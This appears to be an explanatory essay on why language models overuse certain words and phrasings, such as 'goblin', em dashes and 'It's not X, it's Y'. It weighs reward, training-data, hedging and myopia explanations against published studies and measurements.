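Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, fixed several of these problems. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the same 9,853 half-finished abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with four times per million for the base version. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but that figure is very unreliable because the base version used the word only once or twice. The overall pattern is more reliable. Earlier research had identified 32 words as typical of AI writing, and the tuned model used 28 of them more often than the base model did.

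For the new rating study, the tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, where one contained many of the words the tuned model favored and the other few. They threw out every version with "delve" or another notorious AI word so that raters wouldn't recognize the style. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, 90% of them from Africa. Nearly half failed the attention checks or other quality tests. The others gave 4,039 ratings and chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

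Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested whether the preference rate differed from zero rather than from one half, the rate expected from indifferent raters. The regression's published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

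Raters chose the favored-word version 54.5% of the time in pairs without "nuanced" but 46.6% in pairs with it, possibly because "nuanced" had become as suspicious as "delve". The versions may also have differed in other ways that raters liked, such as contrasts of the form "It's not X, it's Y".

Even a preference of 52.4% could matter if it is real, because training applies it repeatedly. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work on bold type and emoji, in which subtle differences in the preference data led to large differences in a model's behavior. But they did not train a model on their own ratings to see whether it began to overuse the words, so their study supports the idea that human feedback could produce the habit but does not show that it did.

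They also assumed that human feedback was the most likely cause among the differences between the base and tuned models, because nobody had shown that instruction tuning leads to overused words. Newer evidence makes this assumption doubtful. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to "Pick a word", and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The models weren't copying the word frequencies of ordinary English, since "serendipity" is only the 113th most common in English text of the 122 different words they gave.

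Parikh then asked the question at each training stage of the open model Olmo 3.1. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, the word was the top answer, at 14%. Preference training cut this to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so the later stages reduced the habit in this model. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in the examples that teach the model to use tools, a made-up random-word tool returns it more often than any other word.

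This result comes from one-word answers and may not carry over to scientific prose. Two smaller open models never picked "serendipity" at any stage, and the base model had to answer in a different format. Still, the result shows that a gap between a base model and its chat version may come from imitation, while rewards have no effect on the gap or even reduce it. Pretraining seems to contribute as well. Parikh asked the models for one-word examples in 96 categories, such as trees and tools, and checked how the base models ranked the few answers that are most popular across all models. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but it made the models give the popular answer far more often.

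### Goblins in ChatGPT

In April 2026, users discovered that OpenAI had instructed GPT-5.5, in its programming assistant Codex, not to mention goblins, gremlins or similar creatures unless they were relevant. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from that week, collected guesses about why the model brought them up. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had amplified their preference. Andy Ayrey thought the habit might come from heavy training on programming problems, since engineers like to call strange bugs "cursed".

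The post's author then ran some short prompts ten times each. When asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. The author took such results as evidence against the human-feedback theory, reasoning that a model trained that way should have said "goblin" here too. But a reward for goblin metaphors in chatty prose gives no particular reason to expect a goblin in a quiz answer. The answer "giraffe" was about as likely under either theory, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

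Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward. The company had first looked into it in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit was much harder to ignore by GPT-5.4. Android Authority's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* reports a nearly 40-fold increase since GPT-5.2.

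The first real clue was where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that called for "playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio of mentions per response is therefore

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

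An average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response of any other kind. A general internet fashion would be unlikely to concentrate the mentions so heavily in one kind of response. But the playful prompt could account for some of the difference, and so could the users, if people who choose a nerdy assistant talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI next took answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Because the compared answers responded to the same task, differences in the users' topics can't explain the difference in scores.

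The Nerdy reward had never applied in ordinary conversations, so the goblins there still needed an explanation. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy condition to other conversations. It also described a loop that would strengthen the habit. Some of the rewarded answers that contain it become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the model produce it even more readily.

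The comparison of rewards is the strongest part of this account. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, it should have favored them in about half of the datasets, but it did so in 76.2%. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, which we would need to know to judge whether chance could explain the difference. It also doesn't give the size of the bonus.

The parallel rise is more ambiguous. The habit could have spread from Nerdy conversations, or some other reward or batch of data could have encouraged mentions of goblins everywhere. If the habit had spread, one might even expect a faster rise where the reward applied. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would separate these possibilities, but OpenAI reports no such run.

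GPT-5.5 is a harder test for the account because it never launched with a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and that a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Such recycled text could well have carried the habit over. But OpenAI doesn't compare the number of examples with the number normally expected, or say whether the Nerdy reward was still part of GPT-5.5's training. If it was, the habit may have come from the reward again rather than from the recycled text.

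OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favored creatures, and it concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, reports goblins and gremlins in its author's ChatGPT conversations going back to GPT-4o. The author had assumed that they were a deliberate imitation of humor from Tumblr, a blogging site where people call themselves goblins, and mentions a reported deal that let OpenAI train on Tumblr's text. This evidence is one person's chat history and a guess about where the words came from. If the guess is right, the data theory and the reward theory are both partly true. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally, so the model may have picked up the words from its training text and then used them more often because of the reward.

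OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes together, researchers could not tell which one mattered if a later model stopped mentioning goblins.

### Em dashes

The em dash may be the most famous sign of AI writing, and it has attracted the most theories. Any theory has to account for large differences in how often models use it. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid markdown, the notation chat assistants use for headings, bold type and lists. These are the em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

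| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. So some models use far more em dashes than the average writer, some use about as many, and Llama uses none.

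Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, argues by elimination that the habit comes from old books. He rejects the idea that models like em dashes because they are flexible or save tokens, partly because GPT-3.5 didn't overuse them. He also rejects the raters' dialect as the cause, because em dashes made up only 0.022% of the words in a dataset of Nigerian English, about a tenth of the usual rate. This test has the same weakness as the dialect test for "delve", because what people write may differ from what they like to read. Most keyboards also have no em-dash key, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, so typed text may contain few em dashes in any dialect. Goedecke instead attributes the habit to a change in the training data between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, when he thinks OpenAI began scanning printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started doing this in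 February 2024. Many of the scanned books would be old, and the use of dashes in English peaked around 1860.

The timing is suggestive, but copying average prose from 1860 wouldn't explain the size of the increase. According to the study that Goedecke cites, dashes peaked at about 3.5 per 1,000 words around 1860 and have hovered around 2.6 in recent decades. A model that copied only average 1860 prose would therefore use about a third more dashes than one that copied modern prose. Goedecke puts the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o at roughly tenfold, and GPT-4.1 uses three times as many as the 1860 average. Unless the scanned books had unusually many dashes, something else must have added to the increase. Goedecke admits that he is speculating, and he makes the good objection that AI prose doesn't otherwise read like *Moby-Dick*.

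Freeburg proposes that the em dash is left over from markdown, where hyphens mark list items and dividing lines. On this theory, a model trained on a lot of markdown learns to put dashes at boundaries. When a user forbids formatting, the model drops headings and bullets but keeps using em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this theory well. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words in a follow-up test that explicitly banned them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't fit, since their em dashes almost disappeared along with the headings. That might mean these two models treat the dash as formatting, which would support a link with markdown but not Freeburg's explanation of why dashes remain when formatting is forbidden.

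Freeburg also compared a base version of Llama with its tuned version to see whether a tendency to use em dashes exists before post-training. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned model produced none. The base model's rate is less than a sixth of the human average, so it's hard to see it as the beginning of overuse. Freeburg acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that no result from an existing model could count against the theory. It explains heavy em dash use by saying that post-training amplified the tendency, and light use by saying that post-training suppressed it. A fair test would need a model that had hardly seen any markdown.

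Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* proposes a version of token-level hedging. Almost anything can follow an em dash, so a model can use one safely before the rest of the sentence is determined. Unlike Freeburg, Lamba makes a testable prediction, which is that models should exceed human dash use most where many continuations are plausible. Nobody seems to have tested it. The theory would also have to explain why Llama, which also writes one token at a time, uses no em dashes.

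Rater preference most easily explains the differences between models, because each company collects its own ratings and sets its own targets. Goedecke mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had added more em dashes because people liked them. On this explanation, OpenAI would have reduced them between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 because people had stopped liking them. But if each company can have its own unseen preferences, the explanation can fit almost any set of numbers, and Altman's remark isn't evidence about Claude or DeepSeek.

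The goblin case shows why outsiders are unlikely to settle this question by ruling out explanations. Alexander's guess came close, since a reward was involved, but OpenAI doesn't mention overenthusiastic raters. None of the guesses in the blog post mentioned a personality setting that few people used, so ruling them out one by one would never have led to that setting. OpenAI's staff also started with only a puzzling word count, but they got further because they could look up which of two answers to the same task the reward had scored higher.

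A developer could do the same for em dashes in an afternoon, by comparing rewards for pairs of answers that differ only in punctuation. Outsiders have to rely on open models. If Olmo 3 overuses em dashes, they could count them at each stage of its training, as Parikh did with "serendipity", and search its published data for the source of any jump.

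## Do models write "It's not X, it's Y" to hedge between words?

"It's not X, it's Y" may be the best-known habit of AI writing, and it has outlasted most of the others. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but uses "corrective framing", a family of phrases that say what something is not, at about 12 times the human rate. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that constructions like "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in some models' creative writing as in human text. The habit also seems to be spreading in business writing. Morning Brew (2026) reports that Barron's found the phrasing in 49 corporate documents from 2023 and 208 from 2025, though one of the companies, Schwab, said its example was entirely human-written.

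### The hedging theory and its rivals

Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article for The Atlantic, reports a version of token-level hedging that several experts pointed him to. Suppose a model has written "This is" and must now describe its subject. Many descriptions are possible, and any one of them might be dull or wrong. On this theory, "not just" is a likely and safe continuation that postpones the choice. The model can then use the obvious description as X, which makes a punchier Y easier to find.

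Oremus gives two other explanations. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist who studies AI writing, told him that human reviewers may have given high marks to answers with the phrase because it gives an impression of nuance. The second explanation is that newer models can pick up the habit from older ones, because developers train new models partly on text from older models and some use AI in place of human reviewers. This can strengthen an existing habit, but it doesn't explain how the habit started.

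*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), an essay named after the classical term for self-correction, argues that models learned the phrase from advertising and other promotional web text, and that raters then rewarded its confident tone. Boggia thinks that writing from left to right amplifies the habit but doesn't cause it. A well-trained model usually produces the word it needs on the first try, so it rarely has to correct itself. But unlike a human writer, it can't delete a cliché before anyone sees it.

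Boggia also compared three Claude models with human writers in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9 times (p = 0.03). In informal answers to questions, the models' rate was 1.3 and the human rate 8.2 (p = 0.05). Boggia acknowledges that neither difference is significant after a strict correction for seven comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.007. The human speakers included Lincoln and Jefferson, so the comparison doesn't separate genre from period. The sample had no human advertising copy, so the promotional theory remains untested.

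Even if the phrase were reliably more common in speeches than in factual answers, that wouldn't count against the hedging explanation. What comes next is usually less certain in a speech, so hedging would also make the phrase more common there.

### Why a safe next word isn't enough

There is a gap in the hedging theory that is easy to miss. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) gives the standard formula for a model that writes from left to right:

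$$P(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So if the software draws every token in proportion to its probability, each sentence appears as often as the model's probability for the whole sentence implies. Writing one token at a time this way adds no preference for safe openings.

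Suppose that after "This is", the model gives "not just" a probability of 10% and each of 30 direct descriptions a probability of 3%. "Not just" is much more likely than any single description, but the model still writes it only 10% of the time. If people also write it 10% of the time, the model doesn't overuse it.

Overuse requires something that favors the likeliest option more than proportionally. A low temperature would do it. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so the share of "not just" becomes

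$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 30 \times 0.03^2} \approx 27\%$$

At temperature zero, the model would write "not just" every time.

Post-training could have a similar effect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model can choose from. This number, the branching factor, is $e^{\bar{H}}$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per token. If a model always had four equally likely options, its branching factor would be 4. In Meta's Llama models, post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

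Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training steers models toward openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. When they gave base models such an opening, the branching factor dropped there too. "Not just" could be another of these openings, which is probably the best argument for the hedging explanation. But a model with only one or two plausible next words has little to hedge between, so the drop could also count against that explanation. The study's main measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can't show what happens at this phrase.

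### "Rather than" in research papers

Much of the relevant evidence concerns a related phrase, "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted its uses in research papers on language technology. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from 2026.

Nobody knows how much of the 2026 text came from models, so the researchers also had models write papers. They gave each model the title and abstract of a real paper and asked for about 6,400 words. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the original model revised it in response. Three OpenAI models did this for 400 papers, and three Claude models and Tülu 3 8B did it for 100 of those papers. Tülu 3 8B is an open model with a public checkpoint from each stage of post-training. These are the rates per 1,000 words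 in papers based on abstracts from 2019.

| Writer | "rather than", draft | "rather than", revised | "X, not Y", draft | "X, not Y", revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | – | 0.04 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
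| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tülu 3, final | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Zamaraeva and colleagues weren't testing the hedging theory, so any conclusion about it drawn from their figures goes beyond their own.

All these models write from left to right, so that shared trait can't explain why GPT-6-sol used "rather than" about 25 times as often as GPT-4o. Freeburg similarly argues that the uneven use of em dashes across models counts against a pure training-data explanation. The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4o's papers averaged under 1,500 words, far short of what the prompt requested. With abstracts from 2026, the gap was only eightfold, perhaps because many of those abstracts already contained the phrase. Every model may also have a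 tendency to hedge that only some kinds of training bring out, but then the training explains why one model overuses the phrase and another doesn't.

Word order is a more direct test. "It's not X, it's Y" starts with the rejected description, which delays the point at which the model commits to one. There is no such delay in "X, not Y", because the chosen description comes first. If hedging were the main cause, the forms that start with the rejected description should have spread most.

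Instead, "X, not Y", which puts the chosen description first, increased much more than "not X but Y". Its raw rate rose from 0.049 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.201 in 2026, but the search pattern also caught many sentences that only looked like the construction. GPT-6-sol judged 38% of the sampled 2019 matches and 94% of the sampled 2026 matches to be real. Correcting for this gives a rise from about 0.019 to 0.189, or about tenfold. A person checked a smaller sample and got 35% and 75%, which gives a rise of about ninefold. After the same correction, "not X but Y" only roughly doubled. "Rather than", which also usually puts the chosen description first, had the second-largest increase.

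So the two forms that spread most usually give the model no extra time. Word order alone doesn't explain their spread, since "instead of" has the same order and fell by about a third. "It's not X, it's Y" was too rare in these papers to measure, and it could have a different cause from the related forms. Adding "not Y" could also soften an X that the model has already written, but the model has made the risky choice by then, so the safety of the next word no longer explains why it adds "not Y".

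Revisions provide some evidence against this explanation. A model revising a draft can see the whole text and has already found words for its main points, so it should have less need to postpone choosing words. Yet GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5.5 used "rather than" more in their revisions. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" less but added more of "X, not Y", as did Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. However, the two Claude models added "X, not Y" mostly in new sentences, which they still had to find words for, and this weakens the evidence.

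The revisions do suggest another kind of hedging, in which models qualify their claims. Zamaraeva and colleagues call a use of "rather than" a disavowal if it qualifies the status of the writers' own claim, often by declining to make a stronger one, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". They had two models classify samples of "rather than" sentences. The classifiers agreed on no disavowals in the 2019 papers or in GPT-4o's. In the Claude papers, the share rose from 11% of uses in drafts to 23% in revisions, and in GPT-6-sol's from 6% to 26%. A model answering a reviewer's complaint about overclaiming would write this way, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. If it is right, models do use the phrase to hedge what they claim, which is unrelated to hedging between possible next words.

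### Do raters and reward models favor the phrase?

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public sets of preference data to see whether raters favor these phrases. The table shows the odds that the judge chose a response with the phrase relative to one without it, after adjusting for length. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
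| Judge | People | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs | 7,000 | 22,000 | 61,000 | 270,000 |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

People favored "rather than" more than the AI judges did. At odds of 1.37, a response with an otherwise even chance of winning would win 58% of the time. But responses with the phrase may have been better in other ways, and the researchers adjusted only for length.

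They therefore also ran a minimal-pair test, in which four open reward models scored 424 sentences from research papers, each with and without its "rather than" clause. All four models gave higher scores to the version with the clause. Because deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, the researchers made a third version that replaced the clause with one of the same length that drew no contrast. The replacement produced between 54% and 70% of the original clause's gain in score, depending on the model, so most of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for more text.

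Each of the four reward models scored the original above the replacement in about 70% of cases, and differences in sentiment didn't explain this. But each sentence had only one replacement, so the scores may reflect what the original clause said rather than the contrast itself. All four models also come from one family, and on sentences from 2019, only two of them clearly scored the original higher.

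The reward models' scores may not match readers' preferences. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from, and each found roughly one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. Three of the four reward models gave extra reward to the clauses that annoyed one researcher, but not to those that annoyed the other.

The researchers also used an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, as a randomized experiment. Each of its 256,000 responses was generated with an instruction drawn at random, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and it lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the instructions were assigned at random, they must have caused these differences. An instruction to state a confidence level didn't make any of these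 forms more common. The effect on "rather than" is small and the models date from 2023, but the result fits the idea that the contrast is an easy way to look careful. It doesn't show that training a model to be honest has the same effect.

Tülu 3 provides evidence against the reward theory, which predicts that a model will use the phrase more after preference training. In 100 drafts from each checkpoint, "rather than" appeared 23 times after supervised fine-tuning, 21 times after preference training and 26 times in the final model. These counts are too small to rule out a modest increase, but at GPT-6-sol's rate there would have been about 300. The final model had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which another theory blames for the habit, so the result is evidence against that theory too.

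Zamaraeva and colleagues reply that post-training doesn't have to produce the habit, which they attribute to the preference data and training goals of commercial developers. They conjecture that raters comparing two responses see a disavowal as a sign of care and never see how tiresome it becomes across a long text. They admit that testing this would require a model with the habit and a known training history. Until someone finds one, their reply has the same weakness as the rater theory of em dashes, because unseen preferences can explain almost any pattern.

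The preference data suggest a simpler answer. GPT-4o, which judged the Tülu 3 pairs, favored "rather than" only slightly, and responses with "X, not Y" or "not X but Y" were less likely to win. We should therefore expect little change even if the reward theory is right. A fairer test would train two copies of the same Tülu 3 checkpoint, one on the HelpSteer pairs, where people favored "rather than" more strongly, and the other on the same pairs with that phrase edited out.

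Preference training can strengthen features of style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), researchers used preference data to train an add-on for a small Gemma model from Google. One of the ten features the add-on strengthened most tracks dashes. The bias toward style was less obvious in a larger Gemma model.

### The Mandarin version

Mandarin has a close equivalent of the English construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), in which the rejected description comes first. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. The human figure is rough because it comes from only 38 occurrences in answers to different prompts.

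Hedging predicts that the rejected description will come first, but the reward theory can also explain that order. Peng and colleagues rewrote answers so that "not X, but Y" became "Y, not X", which keeps both descriptions but reverses their order. They then looked at cases where the contrast was correct but unnecessary. Three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reverse. When the researchers kept only pairs that another model had rated equal in quality, the first three still preferred the original order in 73% to 78% of cases. Reward models score finished answers, so they have no choice between words to postpone. Training an assistant with such a reward model could therefore teach it to put the rejected description first even if hedging played no part.

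The timing of the phrase also fits hedging poorly. The researchers classified 307 uses and found that 28% were redundant, for example because the answer had already dealt with the contrast. The typical redundant use came about 86% of the way through the answer, when the model has usually made its point and can reuse its own words. Yang and colleagues also found that a model's choices generally narrow as an answer goes on. So many of these redundant uses seem to occur when the model has few word choices left to postpone, though nobody has measured the probabilities at those points. The classification is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced the labels and the researchers audited them, but two human annotators agreed on the detailed category in only 66 of 100 cases.

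Peng and colleagues also tracked the construction through the training of open models. All five model families used it more after supervised fine-tuning, and the two with a checkpoint from preference training used it even more after that stage. One of these two, Tülu 3, had shown no such rise for "rather than" in English. But the open models never reached the commercial models' rates, and most stayed below the human rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rise after supervised fine-tuning becomes a fall if answers cut short by the length limit are excluded.

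Tülu 3's preference data don't explain the construction's rise in Mandarin. Among 271,958 pairs, 86 preferred and 75 rejected answers contained it. After adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.33, which is compatible with no preference. The model may have learned a broader style that includes the construction. In English, the judge slightly favored "rather than" but the model didn't use it more, so neither language looks like a simple case of the model learning to repeat a phrase that raters liked.

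### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of hedging, which would measure the model's probabilities as it begins the phrase. Researchers could collect openings such as "This is" from ordinary text and run them through an open model's base version and each later checkpoint. At each opening, they would record the probability of "not" and how widely the remaining probability is spread over direct descriptions. If models hedge, the probability of "not" should rise with the spread of the alternatives, and rise more than it does in human writing. If rewards cause the habit, "not" should become more likely after preference training even where the spread stays the same. Both could be true, and the measurements would show how much each contributes.

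Paech and colleagues have already built most of the tools needed to test this. Their program scans a model's output for unwanted phrases. When it finds one, it returns to the token where the phrase began, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and has the model choose again. To do this, it records the model's options at every step, including the step where "It's not X, it's Y" began. The researchers used these records to train models to avoid the unwanted phrases, but someone could also use them to check how uncertain the model was each time.

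If a model used stock phrases because it had no good direct wording available, blocking them should make its writing worse. With a Gemma model, blocking thousands of words and phrases slightly improved the writing, as judged by GPT-5. This is only a small hint, because so many were blocked that the result shows little about any one construction.

Researchers can also study models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with every token masked and fills them in over several rounds. It can fill in Y before it writes "not just", so it doesn't need to postpone the choice. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories. The same word began 99.8% of the left-to-right model's stories, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening.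 Vicentino didn't count contrasts, and models this small, without any post-training, couldn't settle the question. But the comparison shows that researchers can vary the order of writing while keeping the data the same.

To test hedging, researchers could add the same preference training to both models and then count how often each writes "It's not X, it's Y" in its answers. If the diffusion model used it just as often, the habit would not depend on writing from left to right. Both models would have to learn from text written before chat assistants became common. Otherwise, the diffusion model could copy the habit from text written by left-to-right models.

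## Do models behave oddly because they cannot look ahead?

The hedging theory assumes that a model starts a sentence before it has computed how the sentence will end. The myopia theory uses the same assumption to explain odd behavior in general. If a model computes only the next token, it may write an opening that no good ending fits, or give an answer before working it out.

People use "myopic" to describe a model's training, its computation or its goals. Training is myopic if it scores the model's predictions one token at a time. Computation is myopic if none of it prepares for later tokens, and the myopia theory claims that language models compute this way. Goals are myopic if they don't concern anything that happens after the model's current answer.

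A model can be myopic in one of these ways but not the others. For example, it could prepare a rhyme ten words ahead but have no goals beyond the poem. It could also compute one token at a time and still pursue a distant goal by writing down a plan and following it. Experiments with rhymes and puzzles test how a model computes, so they reveal little about its goals.

### How scoring single tokens can reward preparation

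Pretraining scores a model's predictions one token at a time, but it doesn't follow that the model's computation looks only one token ahead. Many people draw that conclusion, and Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that they confuse what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. This analogy doesn't establish what any particular model computes.

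Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain how training can produce preparation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, runs a computation at each token. Through attention, it can use the activations from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's error in predicting the token after position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$. (The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to track each use separately.) Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

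$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

where $\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$ measures how a small change in the weights at position $i$ would affect the error at position $j$. The terms with $j = i$ improve each computation for its own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at one token to reduce errors at later ones. If a line of verse ends in "rabbit", for example, the error on "rabbit" also adjusts what the model computes before the line begins. Training can therefore favor preparation even though nobody rewards planning as such.

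### Preparation or by-product

Wu and colleagues tested how much of this preparation happens. They distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, even a completely myopic model could have traces of later words in its activations, so finding such traces is not enough to refute myopia.

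To separate the two, the researchers trained some models without the terms where $j > i$. These myopic models could still use earlier activations, but training never adjusted an earlier computation to help a later prediction. If ordinary training gives better predictions than myopic training, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first test was an artificial task in which it helps to prepare early. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but sometimes it must add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. A small network can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each one when the number arrives, before it needs the result. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Even when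 the sum was needed only 1% of the time, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10. These results show that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

Looking ahead helped much less with ordinary English. The researchers trained an ordinary and a myopic version of a small GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The ordinary version had a prediction error of 3.28, and the myopic version 3.40. A version that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what the model does.

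The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. This evidence is harder to interpret because the researchers started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so myopic training had to undo existing pre-caching as well as prevent more. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which limits how far ahead preparation could help. The largest model is much smaller than a current assistant, so the trend suggests more pre-caching in today's models but doesn't measure it.

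### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence against myopia comes from a much larger model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected the model to be myopic, writing most of the second line before choosing a rhyme.

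They had trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude's computation using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. This let them trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". Several were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

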